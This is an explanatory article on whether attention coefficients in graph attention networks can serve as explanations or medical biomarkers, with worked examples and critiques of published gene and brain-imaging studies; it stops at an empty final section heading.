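# Attention coefficients in graph neural networks as explanations and biomarkers

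## What attention coefficients measure and what a biomarker must show

A graph attention network (GAT) is a neural network for data in which items connect to one another, such as genes that interact or brain regions whose activity rises and falls together. For each connection, the network computes an attention coefficient, or attention weight, between 0 and 1. This number sets how much the item at one end contributes to the updated description of the item at the other. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method and tested it on citation networks and networks of interacting proteins. Medical researchers have adopted it, in part because the coefficients seem to explain the network's output. A typical study trains the network to tell patients from healthy people, lists the items or connections with the largest coefficients, and presents them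 as important in the disease, often calling them biomarkers. Whether the coefficients support that interpretation depends on how the network computes them and how much the study claims about the list.

### Three medical graphs

A graph consists of nodes, which represent items, and edges, which connect pairs of nodes. Each node has a list of numbers called its features.

In a gene network, the nodes are genes or the proteins they encode, and an edge connects two that interact. Veličković and colleagues used 24 such graphs from different human tissues, with an average of 2,372 proteins each. They predicted which of 121 functional labels each protein has from the graph and 50 features per protein, drawn from gene sets and immunological signatures. Some disease studies add genetic variants as another type of node. *Incorporating contextual information into KGWAS for interpretable GWAS discovery*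 (2026) links variants to genes and genes to each other, and uses the graph to predict how strongly each variant is associated with a trait.

Kelly, Rimal and Sainju (2026), in *Graph Attention Network-Based Detection of Autism Spectrum Disorder*, built brain-region networks from resting-state functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for brain activity. The scans came from ABIDE, a public collection with scans of 505 people with autism and 530 without. They used an atlas to divide each brain into 116 regions and connected two regions with an edge if their activity over time had a correlation above 0.2 in absolute value. Each person was represented by a separate graph, and the graph attention network used the whole graph to classify that person as autistic or not.

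In a patient network, each node is a person, and the task is to predict each person's diagnosis. The node's features summarise that person's scan or record, and edges join people who resemble one another, for instance in age and sex. Brain-imaging studies more often build one graph per brain. Chan, Girish and colleagues (2024) reviewed 65 studies in *Discovering robust biomarkers of psychiatric disorders from resting-state functional MRI* and found that 82.1% did this, while 7.7% built a graph of patients. An attention coefficient in a patient network belongs to an edge between two people, so it can at most show whose record contributed to whose prediction, and it cannot identify a gene or brain region.

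The neural networks for all three graphs use message passing. In each round, the network updates every node's features by combining them with those of its neighbours. A protein of unknown function whose partners all repair DNA ends up with features that resemble theirs. After a second round, its features also reflect those of its partners' partners. For the brain network, Kelly and colleagues then averaged the final features of all 116 regions and passed the average to ordinary neural-network layers, which produced the diagnosis.

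### One layer, step by step

Graph networks differ mainly in how a node combines its neighbours' features. The simplest take a plain average. A GAT layer takes a weighted average and computes the weights from the features. We write $h_i$ for the features of node $i$ and $\mathcal{N}_i$ for its neighbours. Veličković and colleagues include the node itself in $\mathcal{N}_i$.

The layer first applies a linear transformation, multiplying the features $h_i$ of every node by the same learned matrix $W$ to get $W h_i$.

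Next, it computes a raw score for each pair of connected nodes:

$$e_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}\left(a^{T}\,[\,W h_i \,\|\, W h_j\,]\right)$$

The symbol $\|$ joins the two transformed rows end to end. The formula then multiplies the result entry by entry with the vector $a$, also learned in training, and adds up the products. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. In *How Attentive Are Graph Attention Networks?*, Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021) revised this formula into GATv2, which lets different nodes rank the same neighbours differently.

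A softmax over the neighbours then turns the raw scores into attention coefficients:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in \mathcal{N}_i} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

Every coefficient is positive, and a node's coefficients for its neighbours add up to 1, so each coefficient is a share within one neighbourhood. A raw score of 2 becomes a coefficient of 0.88 if the only other neighbour scores 0, and 0.12 if it scores 4.

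Papers use the term "attention coefficients" differently. Veličković and colleagues apply it to $e_{ij}$ and call the values after the softmax "normalized" coefficients. Kelly and colleagues use it only for $\alpha_{ij}$, and "raw score" is the clearer name for $e_{ij}$. *Incorporating contextual information into KGWAS for interpretable GWAS discovery* builds its "disease-critical" networks from the scores before the softmax. Ranking edges by $e_{ij}$ or $\alpha_{ij}$ gives the same order within one neighbourhood, but the order can differ across neighbourhoods.

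The last step is the weighted sum, followed by a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$:

$$h_i' = \sigma\left(\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \alpha_{ij}\, W h_j\right)$$

Training adjusts $W$ and $a$ together to reduce the error of the final prediction. This objective does not reward coefficients for matching the biology, so if two sets of coefficients predict equally well, it does not favor the one that a biologist would find informative.

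### One node in numbers

In this example, gene A has neighbours B, C and D, and the sum leaves out A itself to keep the arithmetic short. Each gene has a single feature, its activity relative to the average: 2 for A, 4 for B, 2 for C and −2 for D. If training gives $W = 0.5$ and $a = (0.5,\ 1)$, the transformed features are 1 for A, 2 for B, 1 for C and −1 for D. The raw score for B is 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.5. The same sum for D gives −0.5, which LeakyReLU shrinks to −0.1.

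| Neighbour | Transformed feature | Raw score | exp(raw score) | Attention coefficient | Contribution to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 2.5 | 12.182 | 0.693 | 1.387 |
| C | 1 | 1.5 | 4.482 | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| D | −1 | −0.1 | 0.905 | 0.052 | −0.052 |
| Sum | | | 17.569 | 1.000 | 1.590 |

The new feature of gene A is 1.59 before the nonlinearity. A plain average of the three neighbours would give 0.67. Brody and colleagues point out that networks without attention are this special case, in which every neighbour gets the same score.

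Real networks run several attention heads in parallel, each with its own $W$ and $a$. If we add a second head to the example with the same $W$ but $a = (0.5,\ -1)$, its coefficients are 0.12 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.73 for D, and its output is −0.34. A hidden layer usually passes on both outputs as the pair (1.59, −0.34), while a final layer averages them. Researchers who want a single number per edge often average the coefficients too, which here gives 0.41 for B and 0.39 for D. The average makes B and D look about equally important, although each head gives one of them a much larger weight than the other.

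Each layer has its own coefficients. Kelly and colleagues used seven layers with eight heads each, so every edge has 56 coefficients in each direction. From the second layer on, a node's features already include information from other nodes, so a large coefficient for region B may reflect something that reached B from elsewhere. To rank regions, Kelly and colleagues averaged the coefficients over heads and summed them over the edges at each region. Only the coefficients that a region receives from its neighbours can produce a ranking, because those it gives to its neighbours add up to 1 in every head, whatever the region.

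Veličković and colleagues tested how much the learned weights contribute to accuracy on the protein networks. They trained the same architecture twice, once with learned attention and once with equal weights for all neighbours. Learned attention reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.973, compared with 0.934 for equal weights and 0.768 for the best competing method. The learned coefficients helped, but most of the advantage over earlier methods came from other parts of the design. Veličković and colleagues also suggested that analysing the coefficients "may lead to benefits in interpretability", but they said that a proper interpretation would require knowledge of the domain and left it to future work.

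### Attribution, faithfulness, plausibility and stability

An attribution is a score for how much an input feature, node or edge contributed to a model's prediction. Researchers who read attention coefficients as importance treat them as attributions, though other methods were designed for that purpose. One is SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features. In practice, SHAP approximates this average.

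Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of an explanation that authors in language processing had often confused. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process behind the model's prediction, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of it. An explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes the model may be the worst outcome. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) raises the same concern for medicine, where such explanations could spread false knowledge among their users.

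In brain imaging, plausibility usually means agreement with earlier literature. Chan and colleagues found that studies often evaluate candidate biomarkers only by checking whether other papers reported similar ones, which they consider subjective and inconsistent. A familiar region at the top of a list can reassure readers even when it is there for reasons that have little to do with the model's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness because people who could judge how the model works would not need the explanation.

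Testing faithfulness is harder, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers still rely on proxies, which make different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. A common proxy is erasure, which means deleting the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. Another test keeps only those parts and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Both tests treat the contributions of different parts as independent, which is not quite true in a GAT, because removing one of a node's neighbours makes the softmax raise the coefficients of the others.

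Attention has sometimes been given special status as an explanation built into the model. Jacovi and Goldberg reject this special status: "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise." They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees and may be adequate for one model, task or group of inputs and poor for another. On this view, neither a single counterexample nor a single success settles whether attention is faithful in all GATs.

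Stability is how little an explanation changes when the training run, the data sample or the graph changes slightly. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) examined SHAP rankings of biomolecules and found them sensitive to both the architecture and the random initialization. This is a problem for any biological interpretation, because the patients' biology did not change between runs. But stability alone is weak evidence that a ranking reflects biology, since a fixed property of the graph or the method can also produce the same ranking each time.

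### What counts as a biomarker

"Biomarker" has an official meaning in US medicine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) define it in the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016), part of a joint reference work known as BEST. A biomarker is a defined characteristic that someone measures to indicate a normal biological process, a disease process, or the body's response to an exposure or a treatment. It may be molecular, histologic, radiographic or physiologic. How a patient feels, functions or survives is an outcome, and does not count as a biomarker. The working group recognises seven categories:

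| Category | What the measurement indicates |
|---|---|
| Susceptibility/risk | The potential to develop a disease, in a person without apparent disease |
| Diagnostic | The presence of a disease, or of a subtype |
| Monitoring | The status of a disease, or the effect of an exposure, over repeated measurements |
| Prognostic | The likelihood of an event, recurrence or progression in people who have the disease |
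| Predictive | Who is more likely to benefit, or suffer harm, from a treatment or exposure |
| Response | That a biological response to an exposure has occurred |
| Safety | The likelihood, presence or extent of toxicity |

One characteristic can belong to several biomarker categories, and each use needs its own evidence. Sweat chloride is a diagnostic biomarker because doctors use it to confirm cystic fibrosis. Certain mutations in the gene that causes the disease can be both diagnostic and predictive biomarkers, because they also help select patients who are more likely to respond to particular drugs. "Predictive" has a narrower meaning here than in machine learning, where it can describe any feature that improves a forecast. A GAT that separates patients from controls can at most provide evidence for a diagnostic use.

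The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) also sets out what a description of a biomarker should contain. Its example is KIM-1, a protein whose level rises when a drug injures the kidney. The entry gives the protein's name and public database identifier, the source (urine), the biological reason to expect a link, the measurement method (an antibody test) and the unit (picograms per millilitre). The biological reason appears under the heading "biologic plausibility", which refers to a pathway between marker and disease, not to how convincing an explanation looks.

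A typical entry in an attention-derived ranking is incomplete by comparison. The highest-ranked region in the autism study is "Vermis 6", part of the cerebellum, with a score of 3.706. The score has no unit, and obtaining it from a patient requires that trained network and the same way of building the graph. The region is only a location in the brain, so a researcher would have to specify a measurement to get a candidate biomarker, such as the correlation between the region's activity and that of another named region under a fixed scanning protocol.

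### Four claims and the evidence each needs

Reports of attention-derived biomarkers tend to run together four claims of very different strength.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model gave this edge a large weight | The coefficients themselves, with the layers, heads and method of averaging stated, over repeated training runs |
| The model's prediction depends on the edge | Changes to the edge or its inputs in the trained model, with the effect on the prediction compared with that of changing other edges |
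| What the edge stands for is associated with the disease | A statistical association in patient data, preferably in people whom the researchers did not use for training, with age, sex, scanner and similar factors taken into account |
| Clinicians can use it as a biomarker | A defined measurement that different sites can reproduce, and known performance for a stated use in the relevant population |

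The worked example shows that a gene's attention coefficient is not proportional to how much the output depends on that gene. Gene C has a coefficient about five times as large as that of gene D. Deleting the edge to C and letting the softmax redistribute its share raises the output from 1.59 to 1.79, while deleting the edge to D instead raises it to 1.73. These effects, 0.20 and 0.14, differ much less than the coefficients because the output also depends on the features that the coefficients multiply. Both effects are on the output of a single layer. A diagnosis comes several layers later, and the steps in between may amplify or cancel the difference.

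Kelly and colleagues ranked brain regions by attention and separately by SHAP, which estimates how much the prediction changes with each region's features. Only one region, Vermis 8, is in the top five of both lists. SHAP gave nonzero values to only nine of the 116 regions. The top attention scores are close together, with the fifth only 7% below the first. SHAP has its own weaknesses, so the mismatch does not prove the attention list wrong. Kelly and colleagues attribute it to the two methods capturing different aspects of the model, and they advise caution. They still present attention weights as a key source of interpretability and say that their findings may contribute to biomarker discovery.

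A model can depend on a feature that has no association with the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with suppressor variables, which improve a prediction but carry no information about the target on their own. Suppose blood pressure is affected by both a disease and age, and the disease is unrelated to age. A good model will use age to correct the blood-pressure reading. In the paper's simplest version, the disease signal is $Y$, the unrelated variable is $X_2$, and the measurement that mixes them is $X_1 = Y - X_2$. The best linear model recovers $Y$ by adding the two inputs with equal weight. Changing $X_2$ while holding $X_1$ fixed therefore changes the output by the same amount, even though $X_2$ is statistically independent of the disease. The paper lists SHAP, permutation importance (the loss of accuracy after shuffling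 one feature among samples) and a common erasure test among the methods that assign importance to such variables. A brain region or gene can therefore pass a perturbation test and still show no difference between patients and controls.

An attribution method can also give importance to a feature that the model does not use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, but one version of the Shapley value still gave it importance because it correlates with inputs that the model does use. Chen and colleagues do not regard that as an error. In another experiment, they took gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes. The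 version that spreads credit among correlated genes recovered more of the 40 than the version that credits only the genes the model uses. An attribution that is less true to the model can therefore be a better guide to the biology, so researchers have to decide whether to explain the model or the biology.

There is a more general reason to doubt that coefficients alone can support an association. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) compares a simple regression with a neural network that predicts the same pupils' mathematics grades. In the regression, the slope of 0.77 means that pupils with one more point in Portuguese have, on average, 0.77 more points in mathematics. The network predicts better, but none of its weights corresponds to a property of pupils or schools. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that scientists can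 learn about the world from such a model by analysing its behaviour as a whole, and that inspecting single elements is hopeless. Attention coefficients vary with the input, unlike the network's fixed weights, but they too are internal quantities of the model. Without further assumptions, even analysing the whole model reveals only associations. Whether changing a gene would change the disease is a causal question that needs experiments.

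A usable biomarker requires much more than an association. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group asks that a diagnostic biomarker have sensitivity (the share of people with the disease who test positive), specificity (the share of people without it who test negative) and close agreement between sites that run the same test. Performance also depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. The autism classifier reached an average sensitivity of 90% and an accuracy of 89%, which implies a specificity of about 88%, in data where nearly half the people had autism. These figures may be too favourable. Kelly and colleagues write that they reloaded the model and evaluated it on a new random test set in each of 30 runs. If they did not retrain it each time, it had already been trained on some of the test subjects. Even if the figures are accurate, among children in general, of whom about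 1 in 36 has an autism diagnosis, the test would wrongly flag nearly five children for every autistic child it found. The figures are also for the complete network with all 116 regions as input, and do not measure how well any one region from the attention ranking would do as a test.

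## How published studies turn attention into biomarkers, and how far their findings agree

Researchers turn a network's many attention coefficients into a list of genes or brain regions by using a formula to combine the coefficients and a rule for where the list ends. They have not settled on a standard for either. Their formulas measure different things, and the checks they run afterward vary greatly in how much they can establish.

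### Formulas for a ranking

The simplest approach is to add up coefficients gene by gene. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Amogel*, used it to look for genes that distinguish the subtypes of breast cancer (985 samples) and of kidney cancer (657 samples). Each node is a measurement of a gene's activity, of a chemical mark on its DNA, or of a microRNA, a short molecule that regulates genes. The network has two attention layers, and the score of gene $i$ is

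$$R_i = \sum_{j} \frac{\alpha^{(1)}_{ij} + \alpha^{(2)}_{ij}}{2}$$

where the superscripts number the layers. Tan and colleagues average the scores over all samples and take the top 100 genes as candidate biomarkers, although one of their later checks uses the top 200. As printed, the formula gives every gene the same score, since the coefficients a gene assigns always add up to 1. The published list does have an order, so the software presumably adds up the coefficients that a gene receives.

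Teji, Bandyopadhyay and Roy (2026), in *Graph Attention Based Prioritization of Disease Responsible Genes from Multimodal Alzheimer's Network*, write out this second version. Their score, which they call NETRA, is the total attention that gene $j$ receives over all heads $k$ and layers $\ell$:

$$A_j = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{k} \sum_{i} \alpha^{(k,\ell)}_{ij}$$

A gene with more neighbours has more terms in this sum, so the score partly reflects its degree, or number of connections. The researchers trained the model to predict which of 11,229 genes share an edge in a network they supplied, not to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people without it. Large coefficients therefore go to genes that help to reconstruct the network. Any link to the disease has to come from the data behind the network and the node features.

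Jeong, Koo and colleagues (2023), in *GOAT*, adjust for the size of the neighbourhood. They studied 300 Korean patients with asthma and wanted to separate eosinophilic asthma, which involves an excess of one type of white blood cell, from other asthma. They multiply each coefficient by the degree $d_i$ of the gene that assigns it, the "anchor" node, and keep the pairs for which

$$d_i\,\alpha_{ij} > 1$$

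A gene that spread its attention equally would give each neighbour $1/d_i$, so the cut-off selects neighbours that get more than an equal share. Gene A in the earlier worked example gave its three neighbours 0.693, 0.255 and 0.052. Their scores are 2.08, 0.77 and 0.16, so only the pair of A and B passes.

This cut-off does little to narrow the list of genes. The scores in each neighbourhood average exactly 1, so at least one neighbour exceeds 1 unless all the weights are equal. Jeong and colleagues count both genes in a selected pair as biomarkers, so the rule, taken literally, selects practically every gene with two or more neighbours. It would do the same in a network trained on random diagnoses. The narrowing happens mostly in the earlier step that decides which genes enter the graph.

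Another option is to keep a fixed number of neighbours. For each genetic variant, *Incorporating contextual information into KGWAS for interpretable GWAS discovery* takes the $k$ genes with the highest raw scores, and then the $k$ highest-scoring genes for each of those. A variant with no real effect on the disease gets as many genes as one with a strong effect.

Patient networks call for a different calculation, because the question there is which earlier patients influenced a prediction. Keicher, Burwinkel and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal graph attention network for COVID-19 outcome prediction*, connected each patient to the seven most similar ones and predicted admission to intensive care, mechanical ventilation and death. They arrange the coefficients of each layer in a matrix and multiply the two matrices:

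$$M_{ij} = \sum_{k} \alpha^{(2)}_{ik}\,\alpha^{(1)}_{kj}$$

If patient $i$ gives $k$ a weight of 0.6 in the second layer, and $k$ gives $j$ a weight of 0.5 in the first, the path through $k$ adds $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ to the total for $j$. The product includes patients two steps away, which a single layer's coefficients miss. But it leaves out the learned matrices and nonlinear functions that transform the features along the way, so it does not measure how much patient $j$ changed the prediction.

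### What accuracy and literature searches can show

| Study | What the network learned to predict | Checks offered for the ranking or the attention |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Cancer subtype | Classification accuracy, literature search, enrichment in a disease database, tests of the top ten genes in other patients |
| Teji and colleagues | Edges in a gene network | Enrichment for pathways, diseases and chromosome regions |
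| Jeong and colleagues | Asthma subtype | Accuracy of the selected genes, enrichment, literature, protein levels of related genes |
| Keicher and colleagues | Course of COVID-19 | Classification accuracy, attention scores of one test patient |
| Kelly and colleagues | Autism diagnosis | Classification accuracy, comparison with SHAP, agreement with earlier studies |

Studies most often check their biomarkers by measuring predictive accuracy. Jeong and colleagues explicitly judge the validity of theirs by how well they predict the subtype of unseen patients. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, where 0.5 is chance. The genes they selected did better on average than those from four existing tools. This is evidence that the genes carry information about the subtype, but it does not isolate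 what attention contributed.

Most of the gain seems to have come before the attention stage. Jeong and colleagues started from proteins and metabolites whose levels differ between the two forms of asthma, spread their influence step by step along a gene network, and kept the genes that accumulated the most as candidates. The AUROC was 0.93 with these candidates. It fell to 0.69 when they chose candidates by differences in gene activity, but only to 0.92 when they used the proteins that differ. A direct test of attention would compare the genes it selects with an equal number drawn at random from the same candidates.

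The cancer model has a similar problem, because its attention coefficients cannot explain the whole prediction. Tan and colleagues run an ordinary neural network in parallel with the graph network and combine the two outputs, so part of the prediction bypasses the attention layers. On breast cancer, the ordinary network alone classified 83.2% of samples correctly, compared with 86.3% for the full model. These accuracies may also be somewhat too high, since Tan and colleagues describe filtering genes by their association with the subtypes before splitting the samples into training and test sets.

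For COVID-19, there is some evidence that the attention mechanism itself helped. In a cohort of 132 patients, replacing it with a graph method that has no attention lowered the average precision for intensive-care admission from 0.67 to 0.63. (Average precision summarises how well a model ranks the true cases near the top.) A random forest, which combines many decision trees and uses no patient graph, did about as well as the best version of the network, with an AUROC of 0.774 against 0.770. Keicher and colleagues nevertheless conclude that attention can identify the most relevant neighbours. They base this on a figure for one test patient, in which neighbours with the same outcome got larger weights, but one patient is not enough to establish a general pattern. A separate statistical calculation that did not use attention identified the measurements most closely related to intensive-care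 admission, such as the percentage of healthy lung on the scan.

Searching the literature for support is an easier test, and a ranking is much less likely to fail it. Tan and colleagues found published links to breast cancer for eight of their top ten genes and microRNAs, and describe the other two, *RAET1L* and *MIR563*, as worth investigating because of their high rank. Kelly and colleagues report that many of their brain regions agree with earlier autism studies and present the rest as novel. If we count matches as confirmation and mismatches as discoveries, no result can count against the ranking. It would help to know how many of ten randomly chosen candidate genes also have a published link to the disease. The number could be high for a disease as heavily studied as breast cancer.

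Tan and colleagues also tested their top ten candidates for each cancer in other patients, which is better evidence. All ten breast cancer candidates differed among subtypes in independent datasets, seven of them in a single dataset of 244 samples. Of the ten kidney cancer candidates, five genes differed, three candidates could not be tested for lack of data, and two microRNAs showed no significant difference, including miR-126, the top-ranked candidate. The microRNA dataset had only 36 samples, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

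These tests support an association with the subtypes, the third of the four claims in the earlier table. They support the ranking less strongly, because every gene in the model had already passed a filter for differing among subtypes, and genes near the bottom of the list might have passed the external test too. Researchers also define breast cancer subtypes largely by gene activity, so a gene such as *ESR1*, which encodes an oestrogen receptor, is almost certain to differ among them.

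### When the network and the check share a source

Gene studies often use enrichment analysis, which tests whether genes from a known pathway appear near the top of a ranking more often than expected by chance. Teji and colleagues used pathways from KEGG, a public database. Their attention ranking had a normalised enrichment score of about 3.9 for the Alzheimer's disease pathway. This score compares how strongly a pathway's genes cluster near the top of the ranking with the average for random sets of genes.

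But the ranking and the pathway come from overlapping sources. The network that the model learned to reconstruct combined 13 networks inferred from gene-activity data with two built from existing knowledge, one of protein interactions from the STRING database and one of similarities in gene function from the Gene Ontology. Jeong and colleagues point out that the interactions in such networks come from experiments, correlated gene activity and text mining, which links genes that appear together in publications. KEGG's curators also draw their pathways from publications. Genes that researchers have long studied together in Alzheimer's disease are therefore likely to have many connections in the network before training begins. A model trained to reproduce those connections can easily rank the same genes near the top, which makes KEGG appear to confirm the result.

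Teji and colleagues provide a useful comparison, because they ran the same analysis on rankings that involve no attention at all.

| Ranking | Enrichment score for the Alzheimer's pathway |
|---|---|
| Attention received (NETRA) | about 3.9 |
| PageRank (connections to well-connected genes count for more) | about 2.36 |
| Degree | about 2.08 |
| Eigenvector centrality (similar in spirit to PageRank) | about 1.95 |
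| Betweenness (how often a gene lies on shortest paths) | about 1.4 |

Counting each gene's connections alone gives a score of about 2. The attention ranking concentrates the pathway's genes more strongly, and the shared origin of the data does not by itself explain the difference. But the difference may not be specific to Alzheimer's disease. The ribosome, the cell's machinery for making proteins, was at least as strongly enriched, and pathways for cancer, COVID-19 and *Salmonella* infection were enriched too. Teji and colleagues attribute this to shared disease mechanisms. Alternatively, the score may be higher for busy, well-studied genes that appear in many pathways.

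The enriched pathways are also not independent, because those for Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, Huntington's and two other neurodegenerative diseases share many genes, particularly the tubulins, which form part of the cell's internal skeleton. The same problem may affect a check based on chromosome location. Four of the top 40 genes lie in a region of chromosome 12 that earlier genetic studies had linked to late-onset Alzheimer's, and three tubulin genes sit close together in that region. If those three are among the four, the match is closer to one finding about a gene family than to four separate findings.

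One control would be to repeat the whole procedure with the same databases but with gene-activity data from healthy tissue or an unrelated disease. If the Alzheimer's pathway still ranked near the top, little of the enrichment would come from the patients' data.

In the cancer study, Tan and colleagues build existing knowledge into the graph even more directly, connecting two genes if they share a KEGG pathway or a Gene Ontology term in annotations from the tool DAVID. They then use DAVID to check the ranking against known gene-disease associations. These come from a different collection than the annotations used for the edges, so the overlap is indirect, but well-studied genes tend to have more entries in both.

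Tan and colleagues found 14 genes with known links to breast cancer among their top 200, four times as many as expected. But their breast cancer graph contained only about 450 genes and other measurements, all selected for their relation to the subtypes, so the top 200 made up nearly half of it. If the expected number was based on the whole genome, the enrichment may reflect that initial selection and have little to do with attention. Comparing the top 200 with the 250 or so that ranked lower would test this.

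Circularity can also arise from the patients' own data. The other edges in the cancer graph connect genes that are each strongly associated with the subtypes, so the graph already contains information about the answer. In the asthma study, the search started from proteins that differ between the two forms of the disease, and one of the genes it found was *JUN*, which regulates other genes. The activity of *JUN* itself did not differ significantly, so Jeong and colleagues examined nine genes it controls and found that four had different protein levels in the two groups. This is a plausible sign that *JUN* matters, but a search that starts from differing proteins will tend to find genes connected to them, and the check used the same 300 patients.

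The rankings may still be correct. *FOXA1* and *GATA3* are well-established breast cancer genes, so a good method should find them, but a poor method applied to the same graph might find them too.

### Sixty-five brain-imaging studies compared

If attention and similar methods identify real features of a disease, different research groups should arrive at similar lists of biomarkers. The review by Chan and colleagues is the broadest attempt to test this, at least for psychiatric disorders. They searched PubMed and Scopus on 9 October 2024 for papers that applied graph neural networks to functional MRI, and got 158 and 480 results. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, they kept studies that used resting-state scans to predict attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), autism, major depression or schizophrenia, and that named their biomarkers clearly. They excluded studies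 that only showed an unlabelled brain map. Three reviewers checked the full texts independently, and 65 papers remained. The search terms included "graph convolutional networks" but not "graph attention networks", so the review may have missed some attention studies.

The review's tables have 78 entries, and several papers covered more than one disorder or dataset. In 13 entries, the reported biomarkers came from attention. Another 16 used graph pooling, in which the network learns which regions to keep or merge. Ten used methods that trace how the output responds to the input or to intermediate layers, and five used an information bottleneck, which searches for a small part of the graph that still predicts the diagnosis. The methods in the remaining 34 range from learned masks to ordinary feature selection, and are unclear in two cases.

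| Disorder | Entries | Mean accuracy | Regions that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | 42 | 76.1% | Precuneus, superior temporal gyrus, thalamus, prefrontal cortex, cingulate cortex |
| Depression | 21 | 73.6% | Pallidum, lingual gyrus, precentral gyrus, superior frontal gyrus, thalamus |
| Schizophrenia | 11 | 85.4% | Medial superior frontal gyrus, left lingual gyrus, left calcarine fissure, anterior cingulate gyrus, middle frontal gyrus |
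| ADHD | 4 | 71.8% | Middle frontal gyrus |

The recurring regions are a small subset of those reported. For depression, no feature appeared consistently across most of the datasets. For autism, the five regions in the table each appeared in more than three studies. Some repetition would occur by chance. The tables contain 25 autism entries that name regions. If each listed five regions chosen at random from 100, about three regions would appear in four or more entries. Several recurring areas are also very broad, which makes coincidences more likely. The prefrontal cortex, for example, covers many regions of a typical atlas.

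Studies agreed much less on connections. Chan and colleagues found no connection that recurred across separate autism studies, or across separate depression studies. Two ADHD studies both found weaker connections between the frontal and temporal lobes in patients, but the specific connections differed. Exact matches are harder to get for connections because 100 regions form 4,950 possible pairs. Still, attention operates on connections, since its coefficients belong to edges.

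### Why the lists differ

Differences between patients partly explain the disagreement. Chan and colleagues point out that psychiatric diagnoses cover people with different symptoms and probably different biology, so two samples may contain different mixtures of subtypes. But nearly all the autism studies drew on ABIDE, the public collection that Kelly and colleagues also used, and 16 of 20 depression papers used subsets of a single Chinese collection. Much of the disagreement therefore arose among studies that analysed overlapping sets of scans. This overlap also means that autism studies with matching results do not independently confirm each other.

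Large collections have their own problems because they combine scans from hospitals with different scanners, procedures and patient inclusion criteria. An earlier study by members of the same group found that the highlighted features tend to reflect the largest site. Statistical corrections for differences between sites can also change which features stand out.

Most of the studies also had fewer than 1,000 participants, and reported accuracy generally fell as samples grew. This may be because models trained on small samples learn peculiarities of those samples, which then appear in the list of biomarkers. Chan and colleagues add that most studies did not account for age and sex, and that most did not test the model on a separate dataset. A network that partly relies on a difference in sex ratio between patients and controls could highlight regions that differ between men and women.

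The choice of brain atlas determines what a study can find. More than half of the studies (58%) used versions of the AAL atlas, which is based on the brain of a single healthy young adult. It may be a poor fit for children with autism or ADHD, and many of its regions are large enough to contain several functionally different areas. Results are hard to match across studies because other studies used atlases with different boundaries, and because some papers list 30 features while others mention a few in passing.

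Different attribution methods can produce different biomarkers from the same data. The review includes two analyses of the same 184 schizophrenia scans, one using an information bottleneck and the other comparing patients with learned typical examples. Neither used attention, and they reported entirely different connections. Only six of the review's 65 studies used objective measures to test how robust their biomarkers were. Such tests are also rare for gene rankings, although *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules* (Ali, 2026) applied several to a GAT trained on blood samples.

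The review covers every kind of attribution method, so attention alone cannot explain its findings. Chan and colleagues do not report whether attention studies agree with one another more or less than studies using other methods do. Their tables allow a rough comparison for autism, where four of the listed studies used attention to identify brain regions. All four used the ABIDE dataset, as did Kelly and colleagues.

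| Scans | Regions in atlas | Regions highlighted by attention |
|---|---|---|
| 871 | 112 | Inferior frontal gyrus, precentral gyrus, frontal orbital cortex, parahippocampal gyrus |
| 351 | 116 | Hippocampus, parahippocampal gyrus, putamen, thalamus |
| 618 | 90 | Left putamen, left and right insula |
| 312 | 116 | Right posterior cingulate gyrus, right anterior cingulate gyrus, right paracentral lobule, vermis |
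| 1,035 (Kelly and colleagues) | 116 | Vermis 6, 8 and 9, right inferior temporal gyrus, right cerebellum 4–5 |

The parahippocampal gyrus, the putamen and the vermis each appear in two of the five lists, and no region appears in three. Studies that use attention therefore also disagree about which regions matter. But they differ in atlas, model and selection of scans, and five lists are too few to show that attention does worse than other methods. Variation within a single model may also contribute, since Chan and colleagues cite a Parkinson's study in which the highlighted regions differed between attention heads.

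The best agreement on connections in the review comes from one group that kept the model and its use of attention fixed across two depression datasets, with 520 and 667 scans. In both, attention highlighted several of the same connections, including those between the left and right caudate nucleus and between two adjacent parts of the left inferior frontal gyrus. Yet the same model also highlighted the connection within the left inferior frontal gyrus when the group applied it to autism. Adjacent regions, and matching regions on the two sides of the brain, usually have strongly correlated activity in healthy people too. The agreement may therefore reflect general brain organisation, or how the model handles strong connections, rather than depression.

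## Mathematical limits on what the weights can mean

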